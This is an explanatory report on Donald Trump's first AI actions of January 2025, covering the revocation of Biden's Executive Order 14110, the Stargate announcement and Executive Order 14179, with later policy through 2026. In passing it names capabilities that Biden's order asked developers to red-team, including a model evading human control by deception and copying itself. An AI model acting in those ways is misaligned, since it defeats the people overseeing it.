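# Donald Trump's first AI actions of January 2025: revoking Biden's order, announcing Stargate and signing Executive Order 14179

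## What was Biden's AI order, and how did Trump revoke it on 20 January?

In the first four days of his second term as US president, Donald Trump took three public steps on artificial intelligence (AI). On 20 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 actions of his predecessor Joe Biden, including Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110. On 21 January he announced Stargate at the White House, a private data-centre venture of the AI company OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179 on AI, which gave his advisers 180 days to write a national AI plan.

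An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president issues it under powers given by the Constitution and existing statutes, Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can revoke it by signing another. Biden did this on his first day in office, in January 2021, when he revoked several earlier orders on federal regulation, and Trump's list of 78 included that revocation. An order can bind private companies only where a statute allows it. Otherwise, it affects the public through what the agencies do next, which may take a while. The American Presidency Project's *Remarks at a Document Signing Ceremony and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025) records Trump's complaint to reporters on the evening of 20 January: "You sign an Executive order, it doesn't get done for 6 months."

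Revoking an order cancels its instructions from that day on, but not the regulations and memoranda that agencies have already issued to carry it out. Officials have to review and withdraw those separately.

### What Biden had ordered

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages and consists largely of tasks for named officials, most of them with a deadline. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, classes the order in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying primarily to the government and only secondarily to the private sector. That fits most of the order. The main exception was a reporting requirement for companies, which Biden based on the Defense Production Act of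 1950.

Under that act, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models trained on broad data, useful in many settings and containing at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model also had to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had fitted safeguards against these uses.

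Nobody can measure such abilities before a model exists, so Biden's order added thresholds based on computation, which a company can calculate in advance. They were to apply until the Commerce Department worked out something better. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report any group of machines in one data centre that was joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that limit, running at full capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

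The reports had to cover a company's current and planned training and the physical and digital security around it. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters, which anyone who copies them can run) and how the company protected them. Companies also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what they had done to fix the problems. Until official guidance on such tests existed, they had to disclose the results of any they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of computing clusters had to report the location and total computing power of each site. None of these clauses let the government license a model or stop its release.

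Biden also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. To do this, he used emergency powers and amended a 2015 order on cyber attacks, which is why Trump later had to write to Congress.

Biden's order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests, add a companion on generative AI to its existing framework for managing AI risks, and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Biden's stated aim was "promoting consensus industry standards", so companies could adopt the guidance but would face no penalty for ignoring it. The Department of Energy was also to develop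 tools to evaluate whether a model's outputs could amount to nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

Biden gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to buy and use AI, 150 days to issue guidance on the agencies' own use of AI. Under that guidance, each agency would appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. Biden suggested consulting the public, checking the quality of data, testing for discrimination, telling people that AI is in use, monitoring systems after launch, and letting a human reconsider an adverse decision. The resulting directive, according to Fortune (2025), told agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or to stop using them. In the same section of the order, Biden also discouraged broad bans on generative AI in government offices. These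 rules did not cover military and intelligence systems, which he left to a separate memorandum.

All the deadlines given here had passed before Trump took office, so his revocation could end only the continuing duties, mainly the reports on large training runs, and the standing instruction that kept the guidance in place.

### The promise to cancel it

On 2 December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that if re-elected, "I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order". In the same sentence he promised to outlaw AI censorship of what Americans say, and he said he would act "on day one". Barton (2023) covered the rally for the local paper in *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* gives the pledge in full.

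His reason that day was censorship. Early in the speech, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Holds a Campaign Rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa* (2023), he accused Biden and his allies of trying to "crush free speech, censor their critics, criminalize dissent". The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet, reported that he introduced the AI pledge by claiming that Biden's Homeland Security Secretary had admitted to "weaponizing artificial intelligence" against Americans for their political speech.

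The text of Order 14110 only loosely supports this complaint. Biden named disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI, and he asked OMB to recommend safeguards against "misleading" and "inflammatory" output from generative AI in federal agencies. But the order's duties on reporting, testing and procurement do not concern what citizens post online, and Biden listed the chilling of free speech in the privacy section as a danger to guard against.

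In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party also pledged to repeal the order, but on broader grounds. It argued that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

### The case for repeal and the case for keeping it

Once in office, Trump and his officials objected to Biden's order mainly on grounds of innovation and ideology. Fortune reported their complaint that Biden had placed unnecessary burdens on the field. In Order 14179, Trump wrote of existing policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". By December 2025 he was calling Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order directed against state AI laws. The Washington Examiner had reported in 2023 that some other critics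 thought Biden's order an overreach of government power, while others thought it performative and unlikely to change much in the federal government unless Congress backed it.

Biden argued in the order's opening sections that AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Irresponsible use, he wrote, could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security, so gaining the benefits of AI required "mitigating its substantial risks". He presented safety and leadership as compatible. He said that testing systems before release and monitoring them afterwards would provide a foundation for addressing the risks of AI "without unduly reducing its benefits", and he wanted the United States to lead in building safeguards as well as in building AI. He was blunter about discrimination, writing that his administration "cannot--and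 will not--tolerate" the use of AI against people already denied equal opportunity.

The charge of ideology has a clear basis in the text. One of the order's eight guiding principles is that AI policy must fit the administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights", and Biden cited there his own February 2023 order on racial equity, which Trump revoked on the same day as the AI order. Whether that principle is a bias or a protection is a political disagreement. The word "paralyze" is much harder to support. Only companies above the computing threshold had to give the government information about their models, and they did not need its permission. Fortune pointed out that Trump's order of 23 January did not name the policies that were hindering AI development. The burden may have been real for firms that had to prepare the reports or feared stricter rules would follow, but neither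 of Trump's orders contains an example.

Biden's case also had a weakness, which sceptics had identified in 2023, in that everything depended on one president's instruction. A reporting duty set by statute would have needed a vote of Congress to remove.

### The signing

Trump took the oath at the Capitol around midday on 20 January and promised in his inaugural address to sign "a series of historic Executive orders" that day. He listed many of their subjects, including the southern border, energy, electric cars, government censorship and gender, but AI was not among them (Congressional Record, *Inaugural Ceremony*, 2025).

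That evening he signed the first batch at the Capital One Arena in Washington, where the inaugural parade had been moved because of the cold. According to the American Presidency Project's *Remarks and a Document Signing Ceremony Following the Inaugural Parade* (2025), he began speaking at 6.19 p.m. and told the crowd that he would first revoke "nearly 80 destructive and radical executive actions of the previous administration", which would be "null and void" in about five minutes. His staff secretary, William Scharf, described the first document as "the rescission of 78 Biden-era executive actions, Executive orders, Presidential memoranda, and others", and Trump signed it. Neither man named any of the actions on the list. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs first executive order in front of crowd* (2025) reported that it was unclear which of Biden's orders were included.

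Trump signed more documents in the Oval Office from 7.40 p.m., taking questions throughout. He talked about pardons for the Capitol rioters, tariffs, Greenland, drones over New Jersey and, at length, the video app TikTok. He did not mention AI there, in his inaugural address or at the arena, although he ended the government's main AI policy that day.

The written order is hardly more informative. In the preamble to Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump accused the Biden administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". His examples were diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, open borders, and "climate extremism", which he blamed for inflation and for overburdening businesses with regulation. He did not mention AI there. The order then lists 78 rescinded items by date, without giving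 a reason for any individual entry. Order 14110 is the 59th, item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one imposing sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The equity principle in Biden's text is the most obvious link to the preamble, but that is an inference, and the platform's promise of repeal would explain the entry just as well.

The list of revoked orders did not include one of Biden's AI orders, Order 14141, which was six days old and covered the use of federal land for data centres. Shivaram (2025) reported in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* that Trump wanted to keep it.

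Trump thus kept the first half of his Cedar Rapids pledge on the day he had named. It is less clear whether he kept the other half, a ban on using AI to censor Americans. At the arena he also signed an order against government censorship in general, but Scharf did not mention AI when he introduced it to the crowd.

### Which order did the revoking

Many accounts wrongly credit the revocation to the order that Trump signed three days later. *Trump's AI Executive Order and What it Means* (Adams, 2025), a law-school blog post, says the order of 23 January overturned Order 14110. Trump's own wording makes this mistake easy. The first section of Order 14179 says "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". In December 2025 he went further and declared that he had revoked his predecessor's attempt "pursuant to" Order 14179.

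No section of Order 14179, however, revokes Order 14110. The closest is section 5, "Implementation of Order Revocation", in which Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under "the revoked Executive Order 14110" (Federal Register, 2025). That wording implies that the revocation was already complete. Section 2 of Order 14148 had revoked the order with the words "The following executive actions are hereby revoked", followed by a list.

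Trump confirmed the revocation in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, which Congress printed under the title of Order 14148, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He wrote that Order 14110 "was revoked by Executive Order 14148". He was reporting the change under the statutes on emergency powers, because Biden had used Order 14110 to amend the 2015 order that declared a national emergency over cyber attacks. That emergency remained in force. An editors' note in the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, also attributes the revocation to Order 14148, citing section 2(ggg). The note appears in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a legal-research company's copy of the relevant chapter.

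For three days after the revocation, the government had neither Biden's AI policy nor a stated one of Trump's, and lawyers advising companies could not tell what would follow. The law firm Taft noted in *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration* that Trump had not indicated whether he would replace the order with other rules. The firm expected more repeals.

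## What did Trump and the three executives say about Stargate on 21 January?

On 20 January Trump ended Biden's AI policy without mentioning AI in his speeches. At 5.19 p.m. the next day he presented three technology executives to reporters at the White House and announced "the largest AI infrastructure project by far in history". The official transcript, Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), mistakenly places the event in the East Room. Its online editors point out that the video shows the Roosevelt Room, and *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* (Gerut, 2025) also places it there.

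Larry Ellison was Oracle's executive chairman and chief technology officer. Masayoshi Son was chairman and chief executive of SoftBank, and Sam Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Trump called Altman "by far the leading expert, based on everything I read".

### The venture as announced

Trump described Stargate as a new American company that would invest "$500 billion at least" in data centres and the equipment around them. Son more cautiously said the partners would start deploying $100 billion immediately, "with a goal of making $500 billion within next 4 years", which he noted was within Trump's term. He named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as partners, with the chip designer Nvidia as technology partner and Microsoft as a supporter of OpenAI. Ellison said the first data centres were already under construction at Abilene, Texas. He said the 10 buildings there,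 each half a million square feet, would grow to 20, and other locations would follow.

The two lead partners published a joint statement the same day, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). Its sums matched Son's, but it said that Stargate "intends to invest" the $500 billion, which Trump had presented as a minimum. It also said that the infrastructure was "for OpenAI", which nobody had mentioned at the White House. SoftBank would be responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. Son told Trump that the partners had signed the day before, but according to the statement they were still finalising "definitive agreements". Neither the speakers nor the statement said how much each funder would contribute, and a dispute soon arose over whether the money existed.

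Son and Trump also seemed to disagree on whether the $500 billion included Son's earlier pledge. Son recalled that he had promised Trump $100 billion in December, that Trump had told him to "go for $200", and that he was now back with $500 billion, which suggests Stargate was an expansion of that pledge. A few minutes later, Trump described Stargate as "in addition to a separate pledge" of $100 billion to $200 billion from Son. He then claimed nearly $3 trillion of new investment in the country, but gave no list that would let anyone check for double counting.

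### Trump's claims for it

"Largest in history" is plausible if it refers to announced spending. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that the press had reported in March 2024 on a $100 billion project by OpenAI and Microsoft, also called Stargate, and the new figure was five times that. But on 21 January, the only part of the project that physically existed was the building site in Abilene.

Trump also promised "over 100,000 American jobs almost immediately". Altman and the joint text both gave a figure of hundreds of thousands, but no date. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives the jobs expected from a later federal project in western Kentucky as about 8,000 in construction and 600 permanent. Stargate would need about a dozen projects of that size under way at once to employ 100,000 people directly,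 and more than nine in ten of those jobs would end when construction finished. Trump may also have been counting jobs at suppliers, but he did not say so.

Trump said the money "normally would have gone to China or other countries", particularly China. He was referring to Stargate and several other pledges together, and he offered no evidence that this was true of any of them. None of the three executives said he had considered building in China. Son did tell Trump, "We wouldn't have decided unless you won", and Ellison and Altman said they could not have done it without him, which is hard to reconcile with Ellison's statement that construction had already begun.

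Trump's most practical promise was that his government would make it easy for the companies to build their own power stations beside their data centres. "I'm going to help a lot through emergency declarations," he said, "because we have an emergency."

### What the energy emergency allowed

He had declared the emergency the day before, in Executive Order 14156, under the National Emergencies Act. Kranz (2026) explains in *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* that the act grants no specific powers by itself. A declaration can unlock emergency clauses in other statutes. There are about 150 such clauses, and many have their own conditions.

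In the order, which the Federal Register printed on 29 January, Trump told agencies to find and use their existing emergency powers to speed up the leasing, siting and generation of energy. He pointed them to emergency procedures for building in waterways and wetlands and for consultations on endangered species. An agency that wanted to take land by compulsory purchase, or to use the Defense Production Act, had to send him a recommendation first. He directly invoked only one power, which was for military construction to fix weaknesses in the armed forces' energy supply.

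The order could therefore help a company that needed a federal permit for a gas plant, a pipeline or a power line. It did much less for the data centre itself. Data centres mostly fall under state and local siting rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), and state agencies handle many of the permits that federal environmental law requires. Trump did not mention AI or data centres in the order, though he warned of rising demand from "the next generation of technology", and his definition of energy left out wind, solar and batteries.

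Many states already allowed on-site power, and some developers preferred it because it let them build faster than waiting for a utility would. The Congressional Research Service lists a plan, announced a week after the White House event, for 360 megawatts of gas turbines at the Abilene site.

Agencies acted on the declaration. The Interior Department offered energy projects an environmental assessment in about 14 days instead of up to a year, and a full impact statement in about 28 days instead of two years. Kranz's examples are a uranium mine, an oil-loading facility and a coal mine, but no data centre. The Energy Department ordered ageing coal and gas plants to stay open, and in August 2025 it cited the growth of AI data centres as one reason. But it issued those orders under a section of the Federal Power Act that needs no presidential declaration.

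Trump renewed the emergency for another year in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026). He used it more forcefully on 20 April 2026, when he issued five determinations under the Defense Production Act, which the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026) summarises. One of them, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, authorised the Energy Secretary to make purchases and provide financing for large-scale energy infrastructure. The emergency, which until then had mainly served to speed projects up, could now also bring them federal money.

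Kranz thinks the whole approach is legally shaky, because emergency powers exist for sudden crises and Trump was describing conditions that had developed over years. Trump's case rests on future demand. An Energy Department study projected that American data centres would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028, up from 176 in 2023. But in December 2025 the Congressional Research Service still found that the industry had so far secured enough power. The figures are a better reason to plan for a shortage than to claim that one had already begun.

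### Superintelligence, cancer and engineers

Son said, "I think AGI is coming very, very soon." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He said AGI was "not the goal" and that artificial superintelligence, which would go far beyond human ability, would come afterwards and solve problems that people had never thought they could solve. He gave no dates or reasons for these predictions. Altman, who spoke briefly, called Stargate "the most important project of this era" and said he was thrilled that AGI would "get built here".

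Trump then asked Altman what AI would do for medical research, particularly on cancer. Altman suggested that the other two executives might know more about current work, but predicted that "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate", naming cancers and heart disease.

Ellison talked about electronic health records that would let a doctor on a reservation see how a specialist at a leading cancer hospital would treat the same patient. He then described a personal cancer vaccine. He said fragments of a tumour circulate in the blood, so AI could detect a dangerous cancer early from a blood test. Laboratories would sequence the tumour's genes and design a vaccine against that person's cancer. Robots, also using AI, could make the mRNA vaccine "in about 48 hours".

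Ellison's 48 hours referred only to making the vaccine. He did not say how long it would take to show that such a vaccine was safe or effective, and he cited no trial. He presented it as work in progress and as "the promise of AI", and quoting the number alone can easily leave that out.

Nobody raised AI safety or regulation. Trump listed many of his orders from the day before, on the border, energy, diversity programmes and the name of the Gulf of Mexico, but left out the revocation of Biden's AI order. Reporters asked about pardons, tariffs, Ukraine, TikTok and Trump's cryptocurrency, but none followed up on Son's remarks about superintelligence. The government's index to Trump's remarks has 50 subject headings, including cancer research and water management, but none for AI safety or regulation. OpenAI and SoftBank did not discuss safety in their joint text either, beyond a hope that AI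 would benefit "all of humanity".

One reporter asked about H-1B visas, which let companies hire foreign workers for specialist jobs. Trump's supporters were quarrelling over the visas. "I'm sort of on both sides of the argument," Trump replied, but most of his answer favoured them. He said that Ellison and Son needed engineers, and that another of his guests needed them "like nobody has ever needed engineers". He also said that bringing in such people expanded businesses, and "that takes care of everybody". He added that he had used the programme himself, for wine experts and "high-quality waiters". He announced no change to the programme.

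### The question about federal land

The only exchange on AI policy came just before Trump left, when a reporter asked whether he would rescind Biden's order opening federal land to data centres. "No, I wouldn't do that," Trump said. "That sounds to me like it's something that I would like." His wording suggests that he was hearing about the order for the first time, or at least did not know its terms.

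Biden had signed the order, the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a week earlier. Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 in section 4 of Executive Order 14318, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Both presidents wanted to put AI data centres on federal land, but they differed over what companies should have to do in return.

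| | Biden's Order 14141 | Trump's Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | At least three each from the Defense and Energy Departments, if possible, by 28 February 2025 | Sites chosen by the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments, with no number or deadline |
| Electricity | Enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour | No clean-power condition; support for gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" power |
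| Costs | Companies pay for environmental reviews, power lines and the market value of the land | No such clause; a new programme of financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives |
| Security and testing | Security standards for the site and for model weights; an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to evaluate models | Security considerations on military bases; no testing of models |
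| Workers and small firms | Labour standards as a criterion for choosing companies; plans to offer spare computing to small firms | Neither |
| Chips | A share of American-made advanced chips, or a plan to qualify them for use | Support for chip projects, but no duty to buy |

"Dispatchable baseload" means plants that can run steadily and on demand, which in practice favours fossil fuels and nuclear power over wind and solar. Biden had wanted the clean-power and cost terms to stop data centres from raising other customers' bills or taking clean electricity from them. Trump said his aim was "easing Federal regulatory burdens", and these terms were real burdens, unlike most of what he had objected to in Order 14110. The agreement to evaluate models was also lost. For six months after Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, this order had still called for government safety tests, though only of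 models developed or run on leased federal sites.

Trump kept the leasing of land and the push for faster permits, which Biden had wanted issued by the end of 2025 where possible. He went further on environmental review, telling agencies to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would not by itself require a review. His answer in January was wrong about the order, but it was a fair guide to his policy on land.

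A year after the new order, that policy had produced plans and negotiations. In July 2026 the Energy Department's nuclear-security agency chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina for a data centre with two gigawatts of its own power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The Kentucky scheme with the 8,000 construction jobs would turn a Cold War uranium plant into a data centre and gas complex, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The department had also promoted two sites at Oak Ridge in Tennessee in October 2025 and invited proposals. By August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department was not accepting proposals there and had turned to Ohio and Kentucky.

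## What did the order of 23 January require, and what did Trump say as he signed it?

Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and praised Stargate, but he did not set out an AI policy of his own until the afternoon of 23 January, when he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order is less than two pages long and consists mostly of instructions to his own officials.

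### The text, section by section

Trump opened the order by crediting American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and said that keeping it required AI free from ideological bias. The policy in section 2 is to preserve and extend the country's "global AI dominance", for the sake of its security, its competitiveness and human flourishing. The order does not define bias or dominance. Its definition of AI, in section 3, comes from an existing federal statute, as Biden's did.

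In section 4, Trump gave three White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this policy. They were his advisers on science and technology, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security. They had to work with his economic and domestic policy advisers, OMB and any agency heads they thought relevant. He did not say what the plan should contain.

Under Section 5, the same three advisers were to review "immediately" every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order, and identify any that conflicted with the new policy or got in its way. The agency responsible would then suspend, revise or rescind the action, or propose to do so. An agency can replace an internal memorandum quickly, but to change a regulation it usually has to notify the public and consider comments. Trump told officials to grant every available exemption while such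 changes were under way. He set no deadline for the review and did not require anyone to publish the results.

He named only two documents that had to change, both OMB memoranda from 2024. OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10, on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, on how they buy it. Section 6 contains standard legal clauses, including one that prevents anyone from suing the government to enforce the order.

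Trump's order placed no duties on AI developers, such as testing or reporting, and put nothing in place of the reports that Biden had required. The word "safe" appeared only where the order cited the title of Biden's. The order also left out data centres, chips and electricity, which had dominated the Stargate event. It stated an aim of removing ideological bias but had no clause to carry it out. The law firm Mintz (2025) took the first week's orders as the start of a deregulatory approach, in which Trump would remove obstacles where Biden had tried to put up guardrails.

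### In the Oval Office

The transcript, *Remarks by President Trump at Executive Order Signing* (2025), runs from 3.10 to 3.30 p.m. and covers several unrelated documents. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, first introduced the wrong one. After Scharf, the staff secretary, said, "That's AI. Sorry," Sacks started again and said the order announced a policy of making America "the world capital in artificial intelligence" and dominating the field.

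Trump called Sacks "one of the greatest in the world at AI" and signed. "So, that should take us to the forefront, right?" he asked. "Absolutely," Sacks replied. "We got to win." They then moved on to an order on cryptocurrency. Neither man mentioned the 180-day plan, the review or Biden's order.

Axios (2025) correctly attributed the "world capital" line to Sacks, but some reports attribute it to Trump. The mistake is small, because Trump had used almost the same phrase that morning in a speech to the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos.

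Reporters asked about Elon Musk's doubts over Stargate's funding, and their only other question about AI was whether Trump worried that it would replace many American jobs. He said he did not, and predicted that AI would "create tremendous numbers of jobs" and help medicine, including cancer research. He gave no figures or reasons, and did not mention that AI might create some jobs while destroying others.

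He then brought up China himself, saying, "We're, right now, way ahead of China." A moment later he attributed this to "what I'm doing". He had been president for three days, so any lead must have come from earlier work.

### Electricity at Davos

Trump had spoken to the forum by video link at 11.06 a.m. In his *Remarks to the World Economic Forum* (2025), he said the United States needed "double the energy" it currently had for AI to become as big as he wanted. The Energy Department study projects a much smaller increase. It estimates that data centres would use at most about 400 terawatt-hours more in 2028 than in 2023, which is about a tenth of the roughly 4,000 the whole country uses each year. Trump gave no date, however, and may have been thinking further ahead.

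He again promised emergency declarations for power stations beside data centres, and claimed that the arrangement, which many states already allowed, was "largely my idea, because nobody thought this was possible". He argued that a data centre with its own power station would not depend on the grid, which he called old and vulnerable. Companies could burn whatever fuel they liked, he said, and keep coal on site in case a gas pipeline failed.

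### DeepSeek four days later

On 20 January DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a much lower cost. Trump discussed it on 27 January at a dinner for House Republicans at his golf resort near Miami. The transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), records him calling it "a wake-up call for our industries" and "a positive". He argued that American companies could adopt the cheaper method and get the same result without "spending billions and billions". He added that nobody really knew whether the reports were true.

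This fits awkwardly with what he had said the previous week, since a country that is far ahead does not need waking up. He also did not fully explain why a $500 billion building programme was needed if AI was about to become much cheaper. Cheaper AI might attract more users and so need more computing overall, but Trump did not make that argument.

In the same speech he said he had revoked Biden's "destructive" AI regulations so that companies could focus on "being the best, not just being the most woken". None of the duties Biden placed on companies specified what opinions a model should express. Trump also asked Congress to make his deregulation "a fixture of U.S. law" that no future president could undo; without such a law, a later president could revoke his AI order as easily as Trump had revoked Biden's.

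### What became of Biden's measures

OMB missed its 60-day deadline of 24 March 2025 by ten days. On 3 April it issued two replacement memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. These rewrote Biden's rules but kept much of their structure. Agencies still had to have a chief AI officer and publish an inventory of their AI systems. Biden's OMB had separated uses that affect people's rights from those that affect safety, and Trump's OMB merged them into one class, "high-impact AI". Agencies still had to test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, keep a human in charge and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and had to stop using any system that fell short, unless they granted it a waiver.

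The main losses were the specific duties to check for unequal treatment and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The purchasing memorandum added a preference for American products. This part of Biden's policy survived better than most, although it was the only part Trump had singled out for revision.

The duty to report large models ended when Trump revoked Biden's order, which had instructed the Commerce Department to collect the reports. Order 14179 did not restore it. The department had begun asking companies for information in early 2024 and proposed a rule that September to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump took office. California used the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, in a September 2025 law that requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

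The AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, survived the revocation of Biden's order. The Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST in late 2023 to help carry out the order, but its existence did not depend on the order because the text did not name it. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and on helping American industry compete.

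Its tests were voluntary under both presidents, so the government saw some of the most advanced models before the public did, but only if their developers agreed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the process to the Biden administration and describes agreements with major developers to examine models before release for risks involving cyber attacks, biology and chemical weapons. By June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

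### The AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers had 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to submit the action plan to him. The White House published it on 23 July, so they may well have met the deadline.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and describes Order 14179 as one of Trump's decisive first steps. The law firm Paul Hastings counted more than 90 proposed federal actions in the plan, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Many follow directly from what Trump had said in January. He had denied that AI would replace many jobs, and the plan promised automation that would expand opportunities and "not replace human labor", as the law firm Skadden (2025) summarised it.

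They also turned the complaint about ideological bias into a rule that the most advanced models agencies buy should reflect "objective truth" and be free of "top-down" bias. Companies could still sell any model they liked to everyone else. But some official has to decide which answers are biased, and on contested subjects that decision could bring in the government's own bias.

Trump signed three orders after his speech on the plan. The first stopped agencies from buying models judged ideologically biased, the second replaced Biden's order on data centres, and the third promoted exports of American AI. Two weeks later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told an Asia-Pacific ministerial meeting that signing the orders had begun to carry out the plan (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2025).

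The plan is closer to Biden's policy in its section on keeping the government "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models", meaning the most advanced ones. A section on biosecurity follows. Trump had left testing out of the January order, but six months later his advisers wanted the government to do it well.

### State laws and the return of federal review

The next order dealt with the states, several of which had begun to regulate AI themselves. Trump signed it on 11 December 2025, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept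 such laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the outcome depended on judges or Congress. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress recommendations for a single national approach, and another order followed in June, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The June order came after a cybersecurity scare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit software flaws. This alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington, NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. Trump planned to sign a broad order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell, in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), wrote that Trump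 reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders and Sacks, who had by then left his post.

He signed a narrower version, Order 14409, on 2 June. He asked developers of the most advanced models to give the government 30 days to review them before release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet, says that "trusted partners" would also get early access to the models to strengthen their cyber defences. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or steal data. He also specified that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models.

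Biden had not required licences either, but he did require developers to hand over information, whereas Trump invited them to hand over the model. A company that accepts the invitation may show the government more than it would have done under Biden, because officials can test the model themselves instead of reading the company's own results, but it is free to decline and show them nothing. NPR said that any regulation would have to come from Congress, which may be slightly too strong, since Biden had based his compulsory reports on the Defense Production Act.

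In the opening section of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credited the industry's growth to his "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had imposed. He did not present the order's measures as a return to Biden's policy.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. They would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how demanding the review is or whether any company has failed it.

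### Trump on AI risk, September to November 2026

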